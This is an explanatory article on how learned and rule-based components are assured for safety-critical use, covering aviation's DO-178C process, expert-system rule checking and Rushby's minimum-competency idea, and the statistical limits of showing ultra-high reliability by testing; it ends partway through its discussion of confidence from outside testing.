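# Learned and Knowledge-Based Components in Critical Systems: The Assurance Needed Before They Are Accepted

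## What is being accepted, and why do the usual software rules not fit?

Assurance of learned and knowledge-based components is a branch of safety engineering concerned with the evidence needed to justify using them in functions on which lives depend. These components get their behaviour from training on data or from a store of expert rules, so nobody has written it out line by line. Hospitals already use learned software in diagnostic imaging and patient monitoring, and carmakers use it to recognise objects on the road ahead. Airlines are far behind. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) reported that commercial aircraft carried no artificial intelligence, even in their entertainment systems.

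Aviation is cautious about trained neural networks because its rules for accepting software assume that engineers can write down what the software must do and then show where the code meets each requirement. For a neural network, they can write down only part of what it must do and trace almost none of that to specific code. Some engineers want better evidence about the network itself, while others would surround it with simpler parts that they already know how to check.

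### The vocabulary

A critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause comparably serious loss, such as a reactor's shutdown system, an aircraft's flight controls or a ventilator. A component is any part of the system with its own job. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from the US National Academies, defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate. No system is perfectly safe under this definition, and the tolerable level depends on the use. For example, it differs between an aeroplane in military service and the same aeroplane carrying passengers.

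A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a person without braking. A fault is a defect in a component, and a failure occurs when the component does not do its job. When a cracked brake pipe bursts, the crack is the fault and the loss of pressure is the failure. Software faults are design mistakes rather than the result of wear. They are present from release and cause a failure only when an input triggers them.

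Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its purpose. Software can pass verification and still be dangerous if the specification was wrong.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system or component will behave acceptably. Acceptance is the decision that follows, in which a regulator, buyer or operator lets the component perform a stated role under stated limits. Certification is the most formal kind of acceptance. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a third party's written confirmation that a product meets specified requirements.

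### A camera that detects pedestrians

In a car with an automatic emergency brake, a camera behind the windscreen takes, say, thirty pictures a second. Software rescales each picture and passes it to a neural network, which returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score between 0 and 1. More software discards the boxes with low scores and follows the rest from one picture to the next. This whole chain, from raw picture to list of pedestrians, is the learned component. Its output goes to a brake controller, an ordinary program that uses distance and closing speed to work out whether the car is about to hit someone, and applies the brakes if it is.

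The detector can miss a person, so that the car does not brake, or report a person who is not there, so that the car brakes hard, perhaps with a lorry close behind. Engineers can make one failure less common by changing the score below which they discard a box, but this makes the other more common, and no setting is likely to remove both.

The network's behaviour comes from its weights. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs *a₁ … aₙ* by weights *w₁ … wₙ*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is to replace negative values with zero:

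output = max(0, *w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b*)

A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. People draw boxes around the pedestrians in a large collection of pictures, and the algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to shrink the difference between the network's boxes and theirs. Engineers then freeze the weights and install the network in the car.

A knowledge-based component for the same job would hold explicit rules, for instance that an upright shape between one and two metres tall with a swinging lower half counts as a pedestrian. Tambon and colleagues explain that programmers work deductively, writing the rules that govern the behaviour, whereas training derives the rules inductively from examples. An expert can read a rule about swinging legs and object to it, although a large store of such rules is still not easy to assure, as the builders of early expert systems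 discovered.

### How conventional software gets accepted

Aviation has the most explicit procedure, so it is the best reference point. Before considering the software, engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask how each could fail, and grade the consequences. Luettig and colleagues applied this analysis to a learned component that identifies which lamp is plugged into an aircraft's lighting system from the lamp's electrical behaviour. Confusing two colours of lamp does not affect safety. Reporting a working lamp as broken has a minor effect, and reporting a broken lamp as working has a major one. If the component mistakes another device for a lamp and drives current through it, a fire could follow, which they graded as catastrophic. The severity depends on what the system does with the component's answer. The same technique would belong to the lowest of the four levels described below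 if used in cabin lighting, and to the highest if used in emergency lighting.

Severity then sets a limit on how often the failure may happen and an assurance level, which is a grade of rigour for the development work. The figures come from the guidance to the airworthiness rule on systems in large aeroplanes.

| Assurance level | Severity of the failure | Typical meaning | Target per flight hour |
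|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | below 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, large loss of safety margin | below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major | Possible injuries, significant extra work for the crew | below 10⁻⁵ |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | below 10⁻³ |

A fifth level, E, covers failures with no effect on safety. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

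It is tempting to read the table as if level A software were software that someone has shown to fail less than once in a billion hours. Nobody has shown that. The rates apply to failures of aircraft functions, and engineers calculate them from the known failure rates of hardware. For software, as Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, explain, the safety assessment contains no number at all. It rests on an assumption that developers who follow the process for the assigned level leave too few design errors to matter. (Whether testing could supply the missing number is a separate and old dispute.)

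The process is defined by the standard DO-178C, a list of objectives that grows with the level. Most of it depends on tracing. For the brake controller, a system requirement might be that the car brakes for a pedestrian in its path at any speed up to 60 km/h. From it the developers derive a high-level software requirement that the controller requests full braking when a collision is imminent. From that they derive a low-level requirement precise enough to code from, which is that the controller divides distance by closing speed and requests full braking if the result is under 1.5 seconds. A programmer writes the code, and a tester writes tests against the requirement. At the stricter levels, an auditor can start from any requirement and find its code and tests, or start from any line of code and find the requirement that explains why it exists.

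To measure structural coverage, the testers run the tests they derived from the requirements and record which parts of the program ran. Suppose the code contains the decision "if a pedestrian is in the path and the time to collision is below the limit, brake". At level C, every statement must run at least once, which a single test can achieve here. At level B, the decision must also come out both ways, so the testers need a second test in which the car does not brake. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests: one with both conditions true, then one with each condition false in turn. Code that no test reaches points to a gap in the tests, a gap in the requirements, or a function that nobody asked for. According to Redman and colleagues, tracing and coverage together therefore support the claims that the software does what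 engineers intended and that it does nothing else.

### Where the method breaks

The requirement for the brake controller was easy to write. The requirement for the detector would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and no one can do that. A pedestrian may be in a wheelchair, under an umbrella, half hidden by a van, or carrying a mattress, while a life-sized figure on a poster is not a pedestrian. Redman and colleagues treat this difficulty as a general feature of tasks that involve perceiving the surroundings.

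The training data take the place of the missing written specification. The National Academies committee stated that the specification of a learned component is a set of training examples. Such a specification is always incomplete, since nobody can photograph every street in every light. Engineers who rely on it assume that for an input between two training examples, the network's answer will lie suitably between the two labels. If the data are the specification, a bad data set cannot be wrong, because there is nothing else to compare it with, so engineers still need some statement of intent that is independent of the data.

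Developers can usually write a top-level requirement. "Detect at least so many of the people within 40 metres, in daylight and dry weather" is a good one, and Redman and colleagues advise developers to state the acceptable margin of error in advance. But no low-level requirements connect it to the code, as they did for the brake controller, where they specified exactly what the programmer should write.

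Tracing fails at that missing layer. An engineer can print every weight in the detector, but the printout does not describe any intended behaviour, and no one can point to the weights that handle umbrellas. Redman and colleagues mention in passing that developers often remove more than 90 per cent of a trained network with little effect on its performance. Reviewers of a conventional program would call a part that can be deleted without consequence dead code and want it removed, but in a network there may be no way to say which requirement a particular weight serves.

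Structural coverage is a poor fit because a detector can achieve it with almost no testing. The program that runs a network is short, mostly loops that multiply and add, and every picture goes through all of it. Its one decision, whether a sum is negative, comes out both ways thousands of times in a single picture. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen test input achieved complete code coverage. A developer could therefore run the detector once, on a photograph of an empty car park, and report full coverage without having shown it a pedestrian.

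That result is worthless because the behaviour, including any unintended functions, lies in the weights. The National Academies committee gives the example of a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as its main evidence for a bear, even though every line of its code may have been correct. Similarly, a pedestrian detector trained mostly on people at marked crossings could come to depend on the stripes, and no coverage figure would reveal it.

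Conventional assurance treats a software failure as the sign of a fault that can be found and removed. But a learned component makes errors at some rate even when the code is correct, the training went as planned and nobody can identify a defect. This undermines the reason for not assigning software a failure probability in the safety assessment. It also weakens a standard defence in aircraft design, which is to run the same program on several computers so that the failure of one does no harm. Redman and colleagues point out that this protects only against hardware failures, and that it made sense because the software was assumed to be good enough. It doesn't protect against a learned component's errors, because two copies of the same detector given the same image will miss the same pedestrian.

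### What the gap analyses found

The aviation industry identified most of these problems between 2019 and 2021. Redman and colleagues listed eight obstacles to certification when they reported on a project for the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium. The project's members came from Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell, Thales and other manufacturers, as well as NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Besides those above, the obstacles include the difficulty of collecting training data for emergencies, the need to show that a simulator is faithful before training on its output, and sensor degradation, even as minor as a scratched lens. The researchers concluded that the existing rules are still necessary for learned components but not sufficient. They did not offer a replacement, and they judged that methods for reaching an equivalent level of confidence did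 not yet exist.

A joint committee of the two bodies that write aviation standards, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, then reviewed the existing standards for systems, software and hardware. It published the result under two names, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021). The stated purpose was to establish "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise the committee's concerns, which largely match those of the AVSI project. One concern is that a component that outputs probabilities has to work with neighbouring components whose designers expected definite answers. For example, the brake controller's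 1.5-second rule makes no provision for a 60 per cent probability that a pedestrian is there.

These documents identified the problems five and six years ago, but solutions have been slow to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the committee's standard was due in mid-2026 and would cover only levels C and D. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still listed it as under development.

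The National Academies study is the most recent broad statement of the problem, though it describes the field as of the end of 2024. It extends the diagnosis from aircraft to cars, medical robots and power grids, and illustrates the shortfall with two figures. The best image classifiers reach 97.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, while a common expectation for safety-critical systems is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is accuracy per picture, with five guesses allowed at each label, and the second, in aviation, is a rate of failures per flight hour for a whole function. A car camera takes about 108,000 pictures in an hour, and missing a pedestrian in one of them is harmless if the detector finds the same person a thirtieth of a second later. However, misses tend to come in runs, since a dark coat that defeats the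 detector in one picture will probably defeat it in the next. The gap is too large for any choice of units to close, but the seven orders of magnitude that the two figures suggest are not a measure of its size.

The committee explains that the gap persists because training minimises the average error over all examples, which rare cases barely affect. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said at a webinar that machine learning researchers have mostly cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers have mostly cared about the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). The committee wants learned components redesigned so that they keep a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain, the conditions under which they are meant to work. It also tells engineers to build systems that meet the required failure rate even though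 the learned components inside them cannot.

### The case that the existing rules are enough

Dmitriev and colleagues accept these incompatibilities but argue that none of them matters at level D. They limit the claim to networks that developers train and freeze before the software process begins. The network enters that process as a design model, a series of additions and multiplications from which a programmer can write code directly. In DO-178C terms, the network serves as the low-level requirements, with ordinary written requirements above it.

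Their tables list nine of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives as applying at level D, and none of the nine concerns low-level requirements or structural coverage. The nine mostly call for familiar work: the written requirements must be accurate and consistent, the program must meet them in normal and abnormal conditions, and it must run properly on the target computer. A developer can do all of that for a neural network.

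At level D, a conventional program is also accepted without anyone tracing its inner workings, because the worst it can cause is minor. Anyone who wants a level D network's inner workings examined has to explain why an unexamined network is worse than an unexamined program. The FAA has since agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on how to show compliance for a level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins also described its training data, its training procedure and the network's operating domain, although the level D objectives don't cover training. That approval therefore started from the existing objectives and added new kinds of evidence.

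The argument also depends on how the network is classified. DO-178C has a category for files of parameters that alter a program's behaviour, and a file of weights reasonably fits that description. In that category, developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they rule the category out and treat the network as a design model. Whether the same weights are acceptable therefore depends on their category, which suggests that DO-178C was not written with such files in mind.

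The paper acknowledges that its argument does not extend above level D. The objectives for low-level requirements apply again at level C, which brings back the problems of tracing and coverage. Even at level D, the scheme needs written requirements that testers can judge the answers against. The altitude adviser had them because its network replaced a slower conventional algorithm whose answers could serve as a reference. No algorithm gives the right answer for the pedestrian detector, where a miss can kill someone.

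## How were rule-based expert systems to be assured?

Engineers faced the problem of missing reference answers long before they had to certify neural networks. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, knowledge-based components that encode the know-how of a specialist, such as a physician or a maintenance engineer, as if-then rules. By the late 1980s NASA was considering them as aids for airline pilots, for example to diagnose faults in flight or advise on fuel and thrust. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), written for NASA, examined what evidence would justify trusting an expert system.

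### Four rules about an engine

An expert system consists of a rule base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, an ordinary program that applies them. Suppose that a cockpit adviser has two inputs, oil pressure (low or normal) and oil temperature (high or normal), and these four rules:

1. If the oil pressure is low, the engine is losing oil.
2. If the engine is losing oil, shut it down.
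3. If the oil pressure is low and the oil temperature is high, shut the engine down.
4. If the oil temperature is normal, keep the engine running.

The inference engine finds a rule whose "if" part matches the known facts, adds the rule's conclusion to those facts, and repeats until no rule adds anything new. If the pressure is low, it adds "the engine is losing oil" by rule 1 and then "shut it down" by rule 2. With only two inputs, a person can work through every case by hand.

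| Oil pressure | Oil temperature | Rules that apply | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 1, 2, 3 | Shut down |
| Low | Normal | 1, 2, 4 | Shut down, and keep running |
| Normal | Normal | 4 | Keep running |
| Normal | High | None | None |

The rules conflict when the pressure is low and the oil is at its normal temperature. They have a gap when the pressure is normal and the oil is hot. Rule 3 is redundant, because rules 1 and 2 already lead to a shutdown whenever the pressure is low.

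Many inference engines stop at the first answer they reach. In the conflicting case, the pilot's instructions would then depend on the order in which the engine tried the rules, and a few tests might never reveal that another answer was possible. Rushby therefore proposed a test mode in which the engine follows every path that leads to an answer.

### Checking the rules without running them

A table of every possible case soon becomes impractical, since thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations. Static checks analyse the rules instead. *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Preece's review of North American research, dates the first tool for static checking to 1982, when Stanford researchers wrote one for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on cancer treatment.

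Several early checkers compared rules two at a time, looking for pairs with the same conditions and contradictory conclusions. This misses the conflict and the redundancy in the oil rules, because both arise through the chain from rule 1 to rule 2. Rushby makes the same point with a five-rule example in which every pair looks sound but the whole set is inconsistent.

A more thorough checker traces each conclusion back to the inputs that produce it. Write *L* for low pressure and *H* for high temperature:

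"shut down" follows from: *L* or (*L* and *H*), which simplifies to *L*

"keep running" follows from: not *H*

To find conflicts, the checker tests whether both conditions can be true at once, which happens when *L* is true and *H* is false. To find gaps, it tests whether both can be false at once, which happens when *L* is false and *H* is true. To test rule 3 for redundancy, it removes the rule, assumes low pressure and hot oil, and tries to derive a shutdown from the remaining rules. It succeeds, so rule 3 is redundant.

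The checker can detect a conflict between "shut down" and "keep running" only if someone has declared that they exclude each other. Preece describes a Lockheed tool, EVA, that let developers declare such incompatibilities, for instance that no patient is both male and pregnant. He also warns that an anomaly is only a reason to look more closely, since it may be harmless or intended. Rule 3 is harmless as it stands, but it would become a problem if someone later changed rule 2 to recommend reduced thrust and forgot that rule 3 still called for a shutdown.

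If the developers delete rule 3 and replace rule 4 with "if the oil pressure is normal, keep the engine running", every combination of inputs produces exactly one piece of advice, and the rule base passes every check. But hot oil at normal pressure may be a sign of a failing bearing, and a broken pressure sensor could now lead a crew to shut down a healthy engine. The rules would still pass if the developers swapped the two pieces of advice, so that the adviser recommended a shutdown whenever the pressure was normal, because static checks compare the rules only with one another, not with a real engine.

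### Where the unreliability came from

Rushby put much of the blame on how developers built these systems. They typically wrote a prototype, tried it on examples and added a rule whenever it failed, often without writing down what would count as finished. The rules came from interviews with experts, although psychologists had found that people often cannot accurately report how they reach their judgements. Developers also tended to record whatever fitted the notation they had already chosen.

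The inference engine also made assurance difficult. It searches among many applicable rules, so a trivial change in the input can lead to a very different answer. Good behaviour on one test case is therefore weak evidence about a similar case. Some engines also took shortcuts for speed. Prolog, a programming language popular for this work, normally omits a test that stops a variable from matching an expression containing that variable, so it can derive conclusions that do not follow from the rules.

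With no written requirements, even recognising a failure was hard. Almost any diagnosis can look reasonable on the screen, and a mistake may be discovered only when a mechanic strips down the engine or a pathologist performs an autopsy. Rushby quotes the researchers Green and Keyes on the resulting vicious circle, in which nobody required verification of expert systems because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because nobody required it.

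### A limit on bad performance

Rushby proposed separating the requirements that engineers can state precisely from those they cannot. Service requirements cover input formats, speed, the explanations users need and similar matters. Developers can write, trace and test these as they would for any other software. Competency requirements concern the expertise itself and may have to stay vague. An example is that a system should diagnose faults in a machine as well as the factory's own experts do.

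Rushby then divided competency into two levels. Desired competency describes how well the system should perform, usually in comparison with people. Minimum competency is a precise limit on how badly it may perform. He expected the acceptance of such systems in critical uses to depend on this limit and on proof that a system stayed within it. In a short workshop paper of the same year, *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Rushby (1988) explained that the important question about deploying many systems is "how badly can it fail?", because the harm from some failures far exceeds any benefit from normal operation.

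His main example is a program for loading an army division's tanks, helicopters and other equipment onto transport aircraft. Planners want a nearly optimal load, but an optimal load is hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether a given plan is one. The limit on bad performance is much easier to state. Crews sometimes drop the cargo by parachute, and as heavy equipment moves through the hold and out of the aircraft, the centre of gravity must stay within a permitted range. Its position is

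(*m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + mₙxₙ*) / (*m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ*)

where each *m* is the mass of an item or of the aircraft itself, and each *x* is its position along the fuselage. A short conventional program can repeat this calculation for every stage of unloading and reject any plan that strays outside the range. Its author needs no skill in loading aircraft.

Developers might go further and prove that the planner can never produce an unsafe plan. Rushby demonstrates the technique on a textbook expert system for packing groceries into bags, which may break at 30 pounds. A bag counts as full when it holds 6 large, 12 medium or 24 small items. Large items weigh at most 4 pounds each, and medium and small items at most 2. Testing every possible order of up to 100 items from a shop with six products would take about 8 × 10⁷⁷ runs.

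An empty bag is safe, so the proof only has to show that no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one. The rule for large items adds one to at most five others, giving 6 × 4 = 24 pounds. The rule for medium items adds one to at most eleven others, giving 12 × 2 = 24 pounds. But the rule for small items allows up to 24 in a bag, and the fifteenth can bring the weight to 30 pounds. Attempting the proof therefore reveals that this rule is dangerous. Once the developers correct it, the argument covers every possible order, provided that the stated weights are right.

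Limits like these exist when an unacceptable answer is easier to recognise than a good one. For the cockpit adviser, one might be that it never recommends shutting down the last working engine, which a program can check without knowing what is wrong with the oil. Classification is harder. Rushby considers a system that labels aircraft as friendly or hostile, for which nobody has an independent definition of the right answer. He suggests a partial limit, that any aircraft whose fire-control radar has locked on to you counts as hostile. This does nothing about a hostile aircraft with its radar off. The pedestrian detector has the same difficulty, since to reject an output that omits a person, a checker would have to detect the person itself. (Whether a second detector can do that in service is a question of system design.)

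### Choosing the standard

A system can meet its minimum competency requirements and still be useless, so developers also need to measure how good it is. In medicine, according to Rushby, this almost certainly means comparing it with human experts. The best-known comparison tested MYCIN, a Stanford expert system that recommended treatment for bacterial infections. The evaluators mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, ranging from students to faculty, and gave them all to a panel of experts without identifying the sources, so that the panel's opinions about computers could not affect its verdicts. The panel judged 65 per cent of MYCIN's recommendations correct, and none of the nine people scored above 62.5 per cent.

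Whether 65 per cent is good depends on the standard. MYCIN failed in about a third of its cases if the standard is the right treatment every time, but it did at least as well as any of the people who do the job. Rushby advises developers to agree on the standard before they start building, and to keep to it. They can choose the objectively correct answer, which may be impossible to obtain from a living patient, or the answer that experts give from the same information. If they choose the experts' answer, they have to allow for disagreement. Where specialists agree with one another only 70 per cent of the time, it makes no sense to expect a program to agree with any one of them 90 per cent of the time.

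However, this result is weak evidence for a critical use. The evaluation used only ten cases, too few for a difference of 2.5 percentage points to mean much. A percentage also counts a harmless disagreement about an antibiotic the same as a fatal omission. As Rushby observes, tests of this size show that a system can perform like an expert, but not how often it performs badly.

He found a clearer warning in the history of R1, an expert system that configured VAX computers. Experts were meant to examine 50 orders in each round of testing, but they examined only the ten most recent, and after five rounds they judged R1 ready for routine use. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing its configurations and changing 40 to 50 per cent of them. Many of the test orders had been trivial, and the evaluators had disagreed about the right way to configure a machine.

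Human experts can also be a low standard. Rushby cites a study of predictions of students' grades at the University of Oregon, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts averaged 0.37, while a formula that weighted each piece of information equally scored 0.60. An expert system for forecasting the severity of hailstorms scored 0.38 over 453 cases, and a simple weighted sum fitted to the outcomes of only 75 storms scored 0.36. Rushby proposed using such formulas as a minimum standard, since there is little reason to accept a complex system that cannot clearly outperform one.

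### Faults with known answers

Engineers who understand how a machine works don't need a panel of experts to test a program that diagnoses its faults. They can instead use what Rushby calls a model-based adversary, a mathematical model of the machine that supplies test cases with known answers. For an electrical circuit, finding a fault by trying every combination of faults in the model until the symptoms match would take too long to be useful in service, but calculating the symptoms of one chosen fault is easy. The testers therefore inject a fault into the model, give the resulting symptoms to the diagnostic program, and compare its diagnosis with the fault they injected.

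A computer can repeat this as often as the testers like, so they can measure a success rate instead of collecting opinions. The rate applies only to faults that the model can represent. For example, the tests will not cover corrosion between two particular wires if the modellers never considered it.

Some of Rushby's best evidence about rule bases came from a test of this kind. Pearce had compared two expert systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's electrical power system. Developers had written one by hand, with 110 rules, and a program had generated the other, with 75 rules, from a qualitative model of the power system.

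| | Written by hand | Generated from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems found by a rule checker | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated faults diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

The generated system also took half as long to develop. Fourteen faults are not many, and if the model and the simulator shared a mistaken idea about the satellite, the test could not have revealed it. Still, reviewers could inspect the model's account of why each symptom follows from each fault, which the handwritten rules lacked. Rushby compares rules to assembly language, low-level code that suits the machine but is hard for people to review. He wanted experts and engineers to examine the model, then generate the rules from it or verify them against it.

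Rushby's first recommendation for critical applications was therefore to abandon expert systems whose rules have no causal model to support them. He answered the objection that people trust human experts, who often have no explicit model either, by arguing that humans also bring common sense and self-awareness to a problem, and that society tolerates more mistakes from them than from machines. He named medical diagnosis as a field where even experts' knowledge is relatively superficial, so his recommendation seems to exclude a system like MYCIN, however well it compared with doctors.

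### From the 1990s to the present guidance

Most of the research that followed went into static checking, which Rushby thought dealt with the symptoms of unreliability and not its causes. It still produced useful tools, and Preece reports that two of them, KB-Reducer and COVER, found faults in expert systems already in industrial use. He says they worked less well on systems whose rules depend heavily on the order of execution, because the tools treat rules as statements of logic. Four groups adapted methods from conventional software to such systems, but only IBM's had been shown to work on an application of industrial size. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an electricity industry institute funded a review of 134 conventional validation techniques to see which would work on knowledge-based systems.

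Robertson (1997), in *Guest Editorial*, noted that a quick web search turned up knowledge-based systems already in use where a wrong decision could endanger life, including in signal monitoring and operator support. He thought their methods were often as rigorous as those of ordinary software engineering, and that the problem lay in subject areas that people understood imperfectly. Gurr (1997), in *Knowledge engineering in the communication of information for safety critical systems*, reported, however, that the draft international safety standard IEC 1508 strongly recommended against AI techniques in all but the least demanding safety-related applications, because the required safety is much harder to achieve and demonstrate with them.

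Some components have since combined expert judgement with learning from data. Douthwaite and Kelly (2018), in *Safety-Critical Software and Safety-Critical Artificial Intelligence*, examined Bayesian networks, which represent a problem as a web of linked probabilities. Developers often build them from operating data and experts' opinions, so an assessor has to question both. Research on purely symbolic methods also continues. *Hybrid-MKNF for Aeronautics Applications* (2026) explores a language that combines if-then rules with formal descriptions of concepts.

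In June 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on artificial intelligence and invited comments until 12 August. The paper extends the agency's guidance to symbolic AI, its term for knowledge-based techniques. It is a non-binding step towards rules. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency's formal rule proposal of November 2025 covers only machine learning and leaves knowledge-based technologies for later.

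According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, the agency wants developers to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, and to declare the operating domain in which the component will work. The agency distinguishes such a component from a traditional program with handwritten rules in its code, because a reasoning engine draws inferences that nobody wrote down. Developers cannot trace each inference to a requirement, so they show instead that the component is working within its declared domain. The agency accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within bounds. Higher assurance levels require more thorough work.

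This addresses Rushby's complaint about development without stated objectives and directs attention to the knowledge as well as the code, but it does not specify what a developer should compare the knowledge with. For the cockpit adviser, a checker can verify that the rules cover all four combinations of pressure and temperature, but not that pressure and temperature are enough to diagnose the engine. If the only authority on that is the expert who supplied the rules, asking the same expert whether the rules are correct adds little. A causal model of the engine would provide an independent comparison, but the blog post mentions no requirement for one.

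Getting reliable rules out of experts also remains difficult. In a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested questions to put to applicants, including how they selected and labelled their datasets. The list has no question about how they chose their experts or recorded what those experts knew. Other questions cover what a system should not be used for and how the evidence connects to the safety assessment. An applicant could answer these last two by restricting the conditions of use, without stating a minimum competency, which is the worst output that the component may produce under those conditions.

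## Can testing alone show that a component is safe enough?

A buyer who cannot follow how a component reaches its outputs can still run it and count its failures. This works for rule bases and trained networks as well as ordinary code, provided that someone can recognise a failure. The method is practical for modest safety targets, but the strictest targets would require a test lasting hundreds of thousands of years.

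### How long the test has to be

Suppose a component fails in any given hour with probability *p*. It survives one hour with probability 1 − *p*, and *t* hours with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pt*). A component with a higher failure rate would survive less often. Testers therefore make the test so long that a component right at the limit would pass with only a small probability *a*:

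e^(−*pt*) = *a*, which gives *t* = ln(1/*a*) / *p*

If a component runs for ln(1/*a*)/*p* test hours without failing, testers can claim with confidence 1 − *a* that its failure rate is below *p* per hour. For 95 per cent confidence, *a* is 0.05 and ln(1/*a*) is almost exactly 3, so the test must last about 3/*p* hours.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy | With 1,000 copies |
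|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a hundred thousand hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

These are aviation's targets for levels D, C and A. A manufacturer could test a level D function directly, and a level C function with some effort. Testing extra copies in parallel saves time only if each receives different inputs. Requiring 99 per cent confidence lengthens the test by only about half, whereas each tenfold cut in the target failure rate makes it ten times as long. If the component fails once and the testers leave it unchanged, they need about 4.7/*p* hours in total instead of 3/*p*.

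Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same point for NASA with a different calculation. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. To measure that average, testers would have to see at least one failure, which would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with ten thousand.

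According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the standard's strictest level, while another recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What a clean record predicts

Ninety-five per cent confidence sounds reassuring, but a passenger is more likely to ask whether the component will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated the answer for an observer who knows nothing except the test result. The observer begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without failure, high rates have become much less plausible than low ones, because a component with a high rate would probably have failed. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible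 gives the chance of surviving a further *s* hours:

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the result is one half, so a component that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing.

This is consistent with the 3/*p* rule. Under the same assumptions, the observer can be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 3/*t*. But a component with a rate of 1/*t*, well below that bound, has a 37 per cent chance of passing the test and a 63 per cent chance of failing during the next equal period. In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby puts the feasible testing for an aircraft at about 10⁵ hours and the operational life of all aircraft of one type at about 10⁹ hours. The formula implies that, after a failure-free 10⁵-hour test, the chance that the type then completes its operational life without failure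 is about one in ten thousand.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also work backwards from a conclusion. Suppose an observer sees 1,000 failure-free hours and concludes that the component has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must have given it a 46 per cent chance before the test began, so the test raised the probability by four percentage points.

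### Repairing faults along the way

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, so it should fail less often as testing continues. Reliability growth models extrapolate this trend to predict how often the repaired program will fail. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early in testing, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

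Butler and Finelli extended such a trend to the reliability that aircraft need, using data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The most favourable of the six programs would take 45,000 years.

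Those figures assume that every repair works. A bad repair can make a program more dangerous, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without failure. The 3/*p* rule then applies again.

### Confidence from outside the test

Passengers fly in aircraft whose software nobody has tested for a billion hours. One justification is that engineers have examined its design and code and have reasons to think that it contains no dangerous fault. Let *q* be the probability that this is true, and let *p* now be the probability that a faulty component fails on any one demand, such as a flight. The probability of surviving *n* demands is

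*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

A component with no dangerous fault never fails dangerously, so the chance of surviving any number of demands cannot fall below *q*. With *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.001, the chance of surviving 100 demands is 99 per cent, and the chance of surviving a billion is still 90 per cent, a figure that testing alone could never support.

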